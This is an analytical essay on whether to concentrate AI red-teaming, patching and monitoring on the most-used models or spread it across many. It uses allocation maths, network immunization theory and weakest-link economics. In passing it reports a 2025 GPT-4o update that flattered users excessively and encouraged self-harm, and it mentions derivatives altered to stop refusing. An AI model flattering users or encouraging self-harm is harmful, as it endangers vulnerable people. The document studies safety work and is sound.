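# Where to spend limited AI safety effort: on the most widely used models or across many

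## The question and the parts of a model ecosystem

The AI models behind chatbots and image generators are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers set by training on data. Some people use these models for fraud, malware or abusive images. A model can also do harm that nobody intended, for instance by encouraging a distressed user to self-harm. A safety intervention is work that reduces the harm a model does. Red-teaming means testing a model for harmful or faulty behaviour, and patching means fixing that behaviour. Monitoring means watching how people use a model after its release to catch problems that testing missed.

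All of this takes money and the time of a small pool of skilled people, who cannot examine every model. Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish and download models, carries 2.96 million public ones, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of the platform's own mid-year analysis. About half of the platform's models have fewer than 200 downloads each (Hugging Face, 2026). There are also the commercial chatbots. Anyone with safety effort to spend has to decide whether it does more good focused on the few most used models or spread across many.

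### From a developer to a user

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and its weights never leave them. People use it through an app or by writing software that sends requests through an API (a channel by which one program calls another). There are few steps between the developer and the user, and the developer remains an intermediary between the user and the model for as long as the model is in service.

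An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, which makes the chain from developer to user longer. Suppose Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, publishes one of its Qwen models on Hugging Face. A hobbyist downloads it and fine-tunes it by training it a little further on stories. Qwen is then the base model, and the storytelling version is a derivative. People also make derivatives by merging the weights of several models, or by compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The storytelling version then goes through a redistributor, an account that repackages other people's models, usually compressing them so that they run on ordinary hardware. A student finds the redistributor's copy on Hugging Face and runs it on a laptop. Alibaba has no dealings with the student and no way of knowing that the copy exists.

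Redistributors have a role because raw weights are of little use to most people. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model. At its original precision, it needs at least eleven Nvidia H100 processors. At half that precision, it needs eight, which cost about $200,000, excluding the server. Somebody has to shrink a model, host it or build an interface for it before the wider public can use it, and each step adds a party to the chain.

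A single base model can have a very large number of derivatives. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba counts more than 460 open Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives of them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a substantial share of the millions of public models are fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies of comparatively few base releases. Three million may therefore be a poor count of how many models need separate protection, though that depends on whether protections in a base model persist in its derivatives. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when a model passes through many parties, often in several jurisdictions, any one of them can introduce harmful behaviour, and it becomes harder to establish who is accountable.

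### Who has effort to spend, and what it costs

Developers have the most resources and the best access, but they use them on their own models. The choice between a few models and many falls more to groups that can pick which models to study.

Government institutes are one such party. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), now the AI Security Institute (AISI), said early on that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk of harmful capabilities, using training compute and expected accessibility as proxies. Its current research priorities, as AISI describes them, lean towards severe and widespread harm and towards risks that the most advanced capabilities make worse.

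Outside researchers, in universities and non-profits, can test any open-weight model they like and examine its internals. With closed models, they depend on what the developer lets them see. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face do little of the testing, but they can set terms of service and take models down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes removal as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers but a weak one to motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Platforms also struggle to tell reliably which uploads break their rules.

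The cost of red-teaming varies enormously with its depth. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with marked answers, is quick and cheap to run, whereas sessions with domain experts are slow and labour-intensive, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) distinguish the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it. AISI spent thousands of hours building its test suites and can now run several exercises at once on a range of model families. Because the development cost is paid once and shared by every later model, it becomes cheaper to test many models. Expert hours do not get cheaper in the same way, because the experts have to start again on each model.

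Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only when the cheap ones are inconclusive or worrying. In their example from computer security, the evaluator first shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails even then is unlikely to find and exploit flaws unaided, so the evaluator can stop. This screening could make a budget cover many models, but open weights complicate it because the evaluator has to consider what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. Casper and colleagues think testing such attacks exhaustively would take too much computation, and they list evaluating thousands of models among the field's unsolved problems.

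Closed and open-weight models differ more in how many people a patch reaches than in how hard it is to make. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but users don't have to install them.

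The operator of an API can monitor requests, limit their rate and block accounts. As Solaiman and colleagues observe, this work has to keep pace with the traffic, so a popular model takes more work to monitor as well as mattering more. A developer cannot see how a copy on a private computer is used, however much it spends. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed systems and checks on publicly hosted derivatives, but acknowledge that these do not make up for the lack of direct monitoring. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, still lists how often to monitor and whether monitoring should follow the level of risk as open questions.

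### The allocation problem

The problem has a simple mathematical form. Number the models 1 to n and let x_i be the effort that model i receives. Expected harm is then

H = Σ E_i × S_i × p_i(x_i), with x_1 + … + x_n = B.

E_i is exposure, or how much people use the model, which analysts estimate from users, queries or downloads. S_i is severity, the harm from one failure. The last factor, p_i, is the chance that a use ends in a harmful failure, and it falls as effort rises. B is the budget. The task is to choose the x_i that minimize H.

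The answer depends on the shape of p_i. Returns diminish when each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before, as one would expect if testers find the common faults first and the obscure ones later. If the last unit spent on model A prevented less harm than one more unit would prevent on model B, moving that unit from A to B lowers total harm. The planner keeps moving effort until no such move helps, and at that point the marginal reduction, −E_i × S_i × p_i′(x_i), is the same for every model that receives any effort. A model gets nothing if even its first unit would prevent less harm than this common value. Where a unit of effort costs more on one model than on another, the planner compares harm prevented per pound spent.

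Exposure is only one factor in whether a model meets the cut-off. A model with few users can meet it if its failures are grave or its faults take little effort to fix, and a very popular model can fall below it once its developer has dealt with most of the faults testers can find.

Suppose four models cause 70, 20, 8 and 2 units of harm. There are six units of effort to allocate, and each one halves the remaining harm from the model that receives it.

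| Plan | Effort on each model | Harm left on each | Total harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the first | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.1, 20, 8, 2 | 31.1 |
| Even split | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 24.7, 7.1, 2.8, 0.7 | 35.4 |
| In proportion to harm | 4.2, 1.2, 0.48, 0.12 | 3.8, 8.7, 5.7, 1.8 | 20.1 |
| Best plan in whole units | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4.4, 5, 8, 2 | 19.4 |

The best plan places each unit in turn where it prevents the most harm. The first unit prevents 35 units of harm on the largest model, and the second prevents 17.5 there. The third goes to the second-largest model, where it prevents 10, compared with 8.75 on the largest. The remaining three go to the largest, the second-largest and the largest again. A seventh unit would go to the third-largest model, and the smallest would get none until the thirteenth. If effort can be split into fractions, the third-largest model gets about half a unit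 within the budget of six, and the total remaining harm falls slightly, to 18.8.

Putting all the effort into the most used model leaves over 50% more harm than the best plan, because the fifth and sixth units of effort there prevent almost no harm. Splitting effort evenly across models leaves still more harm. Dividing it in proportion to harm comes within one unit of the best result, so a planner who knows little more than roughly where the harm is can still do fairly well.

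These results assume that effort works equally well everywhere. Suppose the largest model is open-weight and only one in five of its users ever installs a fix. Safety effort then can't reduce four fifths of its harm, and the best plan changes to 2, 3, 1, 0, which leaves 68 units of harm. The largest model is still the most harmful by a wide margin, but the best plan no longer gives it most of the effort.

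Returns also need not diminish from the first unit. A determined criminal needs only one way round a model's safeguards, so closing nine routes out of ten may prevent very little of that person's misuse. In such cases, effort below a certain threshold does almost nothing. Suppose a model's harm does not change until the model receives six units of effort, and then falls by nine tenths. The best plan is to spend all six units on the first model, which leaves 37 units of harm in total, while any plan that divides them leaves the full 100. If the threshold is three units instead, the best plan protects the two largest models and leaves 19. How widely to spread effort therefore depends on how many thresholds the budget can cross.

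### What researchers have modelled

No published paper appears to have modelled or tested how to allocate safety effort across AI models. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It borrows a type of game theory that American agencies have used to schedule air marshals and coast guard patrols. A defender with limited resources commits to a pattern of protection, usually a randomised one, and an attacker who has observed the pattern picks a target. Kim and colleagues would use this method to assign scarce reviewers to areas of use such as coding, medicine and law, where an hour of review prevents different amounts of harm. They want the pay-offs to reflect the worst outcomes more than average error, but admit that nobody yet knows how to calibrate them. They do not divide effort among an ecosystem's models, but their approach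 does reveal a weakness in the harm formula. The formula treats the chance of failure on one model as independent of how well the others are protected, whereas an attacker who can observe the protection may choose a model because the others are better protected.

Other researchers have studied how to divide different budgets. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a defender splits a fixed sum between detecting attacks and preventing them, and the best amount to spend on detection falls to zero once attackers are capable enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a red-teamer choosing between many queries from a cheap attacking model and fewer from an expensive one. A forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*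 (2025) is meant to direct scarce defences to the right step of an attack. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies the mathematics of epidemics to the contamination of training data by AI-generated text, but its ranking of remedies comes from the model's equations rather than measured effects.

### Three views

The first view is that effort should go to the most widely used models, because that is where most people encounter any harm models cause. Its opponents would spread protection across many models, because people who intend misuse can switch to a poorly defended one. A third camp thinks popularity is the wrong guide. It would prioritize models by their capabilities, or focus on points in the supply chain where one action affects many models, such as a base model's developer or a hosting platform.

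## The case for protecting the most widely used models first

The first argument for starting with the most widely used models is that they have far more exposure than the rest. Measured by downloads, gpt-oss-120b has at least 15,000 times the exposure of any model in the less popular half of Hugging Face. Spending the effort on one of those less popular models instead would make sense only if its failures were about 15,000 times as harmful, or enough easier to prevent to make up the difference.

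The severity of a failure can vary greatly between models if one failure might help somebody build a biological weapon. It varies much less for fraud, bad medical advice or the encouragement of self-harm, which almost any chatbot can produce. For these everyday harms, ranking models by their number of users will rarely be a serious mistake. The ranking is also easy to make because Hugging Face publishes download counts, whereas finding out how often a model fails requires testing it.

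### What a thorough test costs

Testing a model thoroughly takes about the same work whether it has two hundred users or two hundred million. Testing GPT-5, for example, would have taken as much work if OpenAI had expected few customers. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks on it. Microsoft's red team worked on it for several weeks with more than 70 experts, as miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

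Computing costs follow the same pattern. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports the costs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests models as agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The project spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks once. A single run is weak evidence because agents perform inconsistently. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model.

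A $36,000 test of gpt-oss-120b would cost just over one cent per download, based on one month's downloads. The same test would cost $180 per download for a model with 200 downloads. Testing every public model on Hugging Face to this standard would cost more than $100 billion. The leaderboard mostly measures capability, but a red team studying how agents misbehave on long tasks would also have to pay to run long tasks.

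Shallow tests are cheaper. HELM, a broad set of language benchmarks from Stanford University, cost between $85 and about $11,000 per commercial model in 2022. Other researchers later found that they could cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction so far is a factor of between 2 and 3.5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking had stayed level or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance was falling fast. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. The fixed cost is therefore a good reason to ration deep tests by popularity, but not to leave small models out of a cheap first screening.

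The argument also applies more strongly to the first thorough test of a model than to the fifth. The Hugging Face article describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping benchmarks on overlapping models, usually without publishing the detailed results. A newcomer who picks the most popular model may spend $36,000 to learn what three other teams already know. If teams published their full records, each could start where the last one finished. Otherwise, the returns from testing the most popular models fall faster than they need to.

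### One fix for many models

Popular open-weight models also tend to be base models, and a fix in a base model may benefit every model that developers later build from it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the fine-tuning history of 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, or 90%, were built from 161 base models. At $36,000 per model, testing the base models would cost about $5.8 million, while testing their descendants would cost about $3.5 billion.

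A faulty base model has to be fixed early, because a correction doesn't reach derivatives that people have already built from the old weights. A later correction still has some value, since developers keep returning to the same base models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,286 models on Hugging Face that had both a parent and descendants. For each one, it compared how many models released in the following 90 days built on it with how many built on its parent. The resulting index runs from −1, where everyone stays with the parent, to +1, where everyone moves to the newer model, and the average was −0.53. A developer who replaces a faulty base model with a corrected one can therefore expect much of the later work to start from the corrected version, provided that the old one is no longer the obvious download.

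The chains can also be long. *Understanding the Supply Chain* found that 42.8% of the base models in its data were themselves fine-tuned from other models. A fix to the original model then has to survive several rounds of modification, and whether safeguards survive even one round is a separate empirical question.

### Why well-connected points drive outbreaks

The mathematical argument for protecting the most widely used models first comes from epidemiology. If popular models resemble the people who have the most contacts, protecting a few of them might prevent a disproportionately large amount of harm.

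A network consists of points and the links between them. For a disease, the points are people and the links are contacts that can spread it. A point's degree, k, is the number of links it has, p_k is the share of points with degree k, and ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree.

Suppose an infection travels along a link chosen at random. It is more likely to arrive at a point with many links, simply because more links lead there. The chance that it arrives at a point of degree k is k × p_k / ⟨k⟩. From there it can go on along the point's other k − 1 links, and each of these transmits it with probability T. Multiplying these together and adding up over all degrees gives the average number of new cases that one case causes, which is the reproduction number:

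R = T × Σ k(k − 1)p_k / ⟨k⟩ = T × (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩.

Here ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degree: square every point's number of links, then take the average. An outbreak can become an epidemic only if R is above one. Setting R to one gives the epidemic threshold, the lowest transmission probability at which that can happen:

T_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

Newman (2002) derived this result in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* for diseases that people catch only once, on networks whose links are random apart from how many each person has.

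A hub with ten times as many links as its neighbour is ten times as likely to catch the infection and, once infected, has about ten times as many ways to pass it on. It therefore contributes about a hundred times as much to the spread, which is why the contribution grows with the square of the number of links.

In a random network where 90% of points have 2 links and 10% have 20, the mean degree is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, and the mean squared degree is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 400 = 43.6. With T = 0.3, the reproduction number is 0.3 × (43.6 − 3.8) / 3.8, or about 3.1, and almost all of it comes from the 20-link hubs.

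| | Ordinary points | Hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all points | 90% | 10% |
| Links per point | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that a random link leads to one | 47% | 53% |
| Onward links once infected | 1 | 19 |
| Contribution to the reproduction number | 0.14 | 3.0 |

The mean degree alone is not enough to predict this. A network in which 80% of points have 4 links and 20% have 3 also averages 3.8 links per point. With the same transmission probability, its reproduction number is only 0.85, so every outbreak dies out.

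*Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) models a different kind of disease, one that people can catch again after they recover. In this model, λ is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of recovery. The threshold is λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩, which counts all k links of an infected point, including the one along which the infection arrived. Putting 0.3 into this formula for the example would give 3.4 instead of 3.1. Both results depend mostly on the mean squared degree.

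They focused chiefly on scale-free networks, in which the share of points with k links is proportional to k^−γ. Most points in such a network have few links, but points with very many links are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. When γ is between 2 and 3, the mean squared number of links per point keeps growing as the network grows, and the epidemic threshold falls towards zero. In an infinitely large network of this kind, even the least infectious disease could persist.

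Their standard example was a network that grows one point at a time, where each new point is more likely to link to points that already have many links. Hugging Face may well have grown similarly, since developers who need a base model tend to choose one that others already use. Wei and colleagues found that the number of derivatives per model there also has a heavy tail, with a small minority of models accounting for a disproportionate share.

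### Random and targeted immunization

Suppose a health service immunizes a share g of the population at random. Each attempted transmission then fails with probability g, because it arrives at an immune person, and the reproduction number drops from R to R × (1 − g). It reaches one when

g = 1 − 1/R.

This is the herd immunity threshold. In the two-degree example it is 1 − 1/3.14, or about 68% of all points. Random immunization wastes most doses here because nine in ten go to points with two links, which hardly contribute to the spread. The more uneven the network, the greater the waste. On an infinite scale-free network the reproduction number has no upper limit, so the required share is 100%.

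Now let the health service give every dose to a hub. If it immunizes a share h of the hubs, the reproduction number becomes

R = 0.3 × (1.8 + 38 × (1 − h)) / 3.8.

The 1.8 comes from the ordinary points (0.9 × 2 × 1) and the 38 from the hubs (0.1 × 20 × 19). R falls to one when h, the share of hubs immunized, is about 0.71. Since hubs make up a tenth of the network, this means immunizing about 7% of all points, roughly a tenth of what random immunization needs. Immunizing 7% of points at random would lower R only from 3.1 to 2.9.

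Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared random and targeted immunization in simulated networks of ten thousand to a million points. When all points had a similar number of links, immunizing about 38.5% at random ended the infection, and choosing the best-connected points did no better. On the scale-free network, random immunization never eliminated the infection short of covering every point, while targeted immunization needed about 16%. Their approximate formula for the targeted share, exp(−2/mλ), where m is the number of links each new point brings, gives only 7% for the settings they simulated. The theory was therefore right that targeting reduces the share needed, but it overestimated the reduction.

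They also tested this on a real map of the internet with 6,313 points. Immunizing a quarter of the points at random cut the level of infection by less than half. When they immunized the best-connected points first, the infection disappeared after they had immunized only a very small share of them.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) had reached the same conclusion by studying how networks cope with damage. Their result applies to disease because an immune point blocks its spread just as a missing one would. They built a scale-free network of 10,000 points and measured the average number of steps between any two. Removing 5% of points at random didn't change that average, because almost all the points removed had few links, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. When about 18% had been removed in this second way, the network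 broke into fragments.

Real networks depended even more on their hubs. When Albert and colleagues removed the most connected points first, a map of the internet fell apart after losing about 3% of its points, and a sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart after losing 6.7%. This can be good news for a defender who wants to stop something from spreading, because the routes depend on so few points.

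### Finding hubs without a map

Targeted immunization requires knowing how many connections every point in the network has. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, describes this as the strategy's main practical weakness, because planners can target better when they know more of the network, but in practice they usually know only part of it.

*Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes picking people at random, asking each to name one random acquaintance, and immunizing the acquaintance. This avoids much of the problem because nobody has to count anyone's contacts. It works because a person with many contacts can be named by many people. In the two-degree example, a random point is a hub 10% of the time, but a random neighbour of a random point is a hub 53% of the time.

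With the example's numbers, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a threshold of about 18% of points. To reach it, the planner would question roughly a quarter of the network. This would immunize nearly three quarters of the hubs and about one in eight ordinary points, which get doses only because a neighbour named them. The method needs about two and a half times as many doses as perfect targeting, but only a little over a quarter of what random immunization needs.

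Cohen and colleagues found that their method lowered the threshold from nearly 100% to around 25% on scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3. Immunizing only people named by at least two others lowers it further but requires more questions. They also expected the method to be harder to cheat than targeting, since it relies on what people report about others rather than about themselves. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) presented a method that also needs only local information and performs almost as well as full targeting on three real social networks.

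AI researchers could copy the procedure with little effort. They would draw derivatives at random from Hugging Face, look up the base model listed for each, and prioritize those base models. A base model with a thousand derivatives would be selected a thousand times as often as one with a single derivative.

### When hubs are not the best targets

Degree is a rough measure of importance, and network scientists have found several situations in which it misleads. One is a population divided into tight communities with few contacts between them. A person with only four contacts, two in each of two towns, may be the only route by which a disease spreads from one town to the other.

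Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated epidemics on artificial networks with this structure and on friendship data from five American universities. They compared immunization by degree with immunization by betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other points that run through a given point. The stronger the communities, the less the two rankings agreed and the better immunization by betweenness worked. Its advantage was greatest when vaccine was scarce. A third measure, which counts how often a random walk between two other points passes through a given one, worked best overall.

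AI safety work can cover only a tiny share of models. Nobody is going to thoroughly test 7% of three million models, which is more than 200,000. At such low coverage, a planner who looks only at the largest hubs may protect several models in one cluster while leaving the routes to other clusters unprotected. On Hugging Face, merged models are plausible bridges between clusters because each combines weights from more than one parent. Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 of them.

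Salathé and Jones also devised a way to find bridges without a map. It follows a random path from point to point until it reaches one linked to only one of the points already visited, which suggests the path has probably entered a new community. *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2013) refined the method to look for bridges with many links to other communities. When communities are almost completely separate, though, protecting bridges achieves little, because outbreaks seldom cross between them. The acquaintance method then does slightly better, because it finds some of the well-connected points inside each community.

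Hubs can also be redundant. In *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, Morone and Makse (2015) looked for the smallest set of points whose removal breaks a network into pieces. They scored each point by its collective influence, which is its number of links minus one, multiplied by the sum of the same quantity over all points a fixed number of steps away. At a distance of one step, a point with 20 links whose neighbours have 2 links each scores 19 × 20 = 380. A point with only 3 links, each leading to a hub with 100, scores 2 × 3 × 99 = 594, so it is the better one to remove despite having fewer links.

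Morone and Makse tested the score on Twitter users. Removing enough high-scoring users broke up the network, while removing the same number by degree or other common rankings left between 30% and 70% of it connected. Twitter's hubs were largely connected to one another, so removing a second and third hub from the same group added little. In a simulated vaccination campaign based on the phone calls of 14 million people in Mexico, choosing people by the score similarly reduced the number who had to be vaccinated. Someone choosing AI models by popularity would make the equivalent mistake if they tested five near-identical releases from one family because all five are in the top ten.

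Researchers also dispute how common the scale-free pattern is. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, ran statistical tests on 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest standard for being scale-free, and 49% showed no direct or indirect evidence of it. A log-normal distribution, which can also have a heavy tail, fitted the data at least as well as a power law in 88% of cases.

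Other physicists objected to the test. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that real networks are too small to show the pattern cleanly, and that a method designed for finite systems finds it in many of them. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) thinks one side is talking about existing data and the other about what a network would become if it grew forever. According to Holme, most people in the field had already concluded that a heavy tail matters more than an exact power law.

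Holme's point mostly settles the matter for the choice between a few models and many. The two-degree example has no power law, yet targeting hubs still needs only a tenth of the doses. But the claim that random protection always fails is strictly true only of infinite networks. Under Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula, the threshold for their standard network shrinks slowly with size, from about 0.07 at ten thousand points to 0.05 at a million. The benefit of targeting may also be small where the tail is thin. Broido and Clauset found that an exponential distribution, which makes very large hubs rare, fitted better than a power law in 41% of networks and worse in 33%.

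### What has to hold for AI models

These results apply to AI only if harm spreads through links between models, protecting a model blocks that spread, and somebody knows which models are linked.

Harm spreads through the software around AI models because a program that uses a faulty library takes on the library's fault. Hu and Nie (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 open-source components used to build and run language models, with 28,704 dependencies between them. The five best-connected components had an average of 1,207 dependents each, so fixing one of them can protect many programs.

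The obvious links between models run from base model to derivative, and a derivative may inherit its base model's faults. In an epidemic, a hub is dangerous because it is both likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to many others. Inheritance between models runs in only one direction, so a base model with a thousand derivatives can pass a fault to all of them but cannot inherit one from any of them. The network that Wei and colleagues reconstructed has 682,785 links among 685,139 models, or about one recorded parent each, so a model with many derivatives has no more sources of inherited faults than a model with none. The benefit of protecting a base model therefore grows in proportion to the number of its descendants, not to the square of that number as it does in an epidemic.

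The same map contains 29,362 separate families, the largest with 44% of the models. A fault can spread by inheritance only within its own family, however popular the model it started in.

Much misuse doesn't spread from one model to another. When a criminal writes scam messages with one chatbot, no other chatbot becomes more dangerous. This kind of harm has no herd immunity threshold, and protecting a popular model does nothing for users of an unprotected one. It may even hurt them if criminals move to the model they use. Exposure and fixed costs can still make concentrating on popular models the best policy in such cases, but the epidemic formulas add nothing to the argument for it.

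The requirement that protection block spread is equally demanding. In the models of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, an immune point never catches or passes on the infection. If immunization instead worked on only half of the points that receive it, immunizing every hub in the two-degree example would leave a reproduction number of 1.6, and the epidemic would continue. Immunizing hubs alone can stop it only if immunization works more than about 71% of the time. Safety measures for open-weight models may fall short of that, because users can decline to install a corrected version and anyone can train a model further.

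Records of which models were built from which are sparse. Wei and colleagues found a usable record of parentage for 750,495 of the 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face in February 2026, or 29%. Some of the rest are original models, and some are derivatives whose makers never said what they started from. The acquaintance method misses these derivatives too, because it depends on makers naming the base model.

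Links between organisations are no easier to see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and extracted links from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. It found about 9,700 organisations but warns that the map is incomplete, because public documents leave out private deals and the search favoured the best-known developers. A company that builds its product on somebody else's open-weight model without disclosing it may appear on neither map, which would make the base model look less important than it is.

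## The case for spreading protection across many models

If OpenAI closes a gap in ChatGPT's safeguards, someone who wants to write malware can try Qwen, and then a derivative that nobody has tested. Displacement, the movement of misuse from a protected model to a less protected one, could therefore cancel much of the benefit of protecting popular models. How often people switch is an empirical question, but economists have long had a way to calculate how much switching would matter.

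### Weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how individual contributions to a public good combine into the amount that a community gets. (A public good benefits everybody, including people who did nothing to provide it.) Economists had usually just added the contributions up. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest one matters, and sometimes only the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, using the defence of a walled city as the example:

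- **Total effort:** the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, x_1 + … + x_n.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest stretch, so protection is min(x_1, …, x_n).
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, so protection is max(x_1, …, x_n).

Unintended harm mostly follows the total-effort rule. A distressed teenager who confides in one chatbot does not go looking for a less safe one, so making that chatbot safer helps its users however safe the others are, and the gains add up across models. Deliberate misuse follows the weakest-link rule when several models can do the job, because a fraudster can use whichever one does not refuse. Research that has to succeed only once follows the best-shot rule. If one laboratory publishes a training method that stops chatbots from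 encouraging self-harm, every developer can use it, and the second-best method adds little.

In Varian's model, each party weighs the cost of its own effort against what it gains if the system works. Under the total-effort rule, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since nobody gains by making more effort than that party does. When parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable because each newcomer might have the lowest ratio, which is a problem for a platform with nearly three million models.

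Hirshleifer was more optimistic about weakest links. Anyone who shirks also lowers their own protection, so people should free-ride less than under the other two rules. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this. But a hobbyist who publishes a model without safeguards loses hardly anything when a stranger uses it for fraud. Large developers have customers and reputations to protect, so they will do some testing anyway. Outside money may therefore add more protection where developers have no such reason to spend their own.

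Varian also looked at how the law could correct the incentives. In the weakest-link case, making parties pay for every failure does not generally work. A standard of due care, under which a party pays only if it fell short, works better. The AI equivalent would be a minimum level of protection that every model has to meet.

### The four models with switching

In the earlier example, with harms of 70, 20, 8 and 2 and each unit of effort halving a model's harm, the best plan for six whole units was 4, 2, 0, 0. Now suppose that a share s of all the harm comes from people who will switch models, and that all four models are equally useful to them. They use whichever model has the least protection. If h_i is the original harm from model i and m is the smallest amount of effort that any model receives, the remaining harm is

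H = (1 − s) × Σ h_i × 2^(−x_i) + 100s × 2^(−m).

The 4, 2, 0, 0 plan leaves the last two models unprotected, so m is zero and people who switch lose nothing. Total harm is 19.4 × (1 − s) + 100s. The even split gives every model 1.5 units, so nobody gains by switching and total harm is 35.4 for any s. The two plans have equal total harm when s = (35.4 − 19.4) / (100 − 19.4), or about 20%.

| Share of harm from people who switch | Harm left by 4, 2, 0, 0 | Harm left by an even split | Harm left by 3, 1, 1, 1 |
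|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 35.4 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 27.4 | 35.4 | 26.4 |
| 20% | 35.5 | 35.4 | 29.0 |
| 50% | 59.7 | 35.4 | 36.9 |

The last column shows a compromise that gives each model one unit and puts the other two on the largest. It beats 4, 2, 0, 0 when people who switch cause more than about 8% of the harm, and it beats the even split when they cause less than about 44%. Hirshleifer (1985) described similar cases between total effort and weakest link in a correction to the original paper. In these cases, every contribution counts but the smallest count most. For a planner who is unsure how many people switch, giving every model a little protection and the largest model more is safer than either extreme.

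The result changes if the unprotected models are worse at the task. Suppose someone who switches can do only half as much harm with the last two models as with the first two. The even split then matches the 4, 2, 0, 0 split only when people who switch cause 52% of the harm. If they can do less than about 35% as much harm with the last two, the even split always does worse.

The number of models matters even more. Spreading six units over four models cuts the harm from people who switch by 65%, compared with about 4% when the same six units are spread over a hundred equally useful models. A planner can give each model a meaningful minimum of protection only against kinds of misuse that few models are good enough to support.

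Some developers also weaken their models' safeguards on purpose. The derivatives that *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studied include models that developers had trained on harmful data or altered to stop them refusing requests. Red-teaming such a model achieves nothing because its developer does not want the fault fixed, and deleting it does not remove existing copies. The weakest-link argument is therefore much weaker for small open-weight models. It is stronger for a group of closed models with similar abilities, because each operator can enforce a minimum level of protection and has something to lose if its model is the easiest to misuse.

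### Monoculture

In a monoculture, many users depend on the same or similar systems and so are exposed to the same flaws. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer operating systems and similar software sold in the United States in 2002. Computer worms such as Slammer could spread from machine to machine because nearly all of the machines had the same vulnerabilities.

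Geer and colleagues pointed out that spare machines protect well against random faults but don't help against a shared flaw, because one attack can reach the spares too. They proposed using different kinds of system, with no operating system running on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry.

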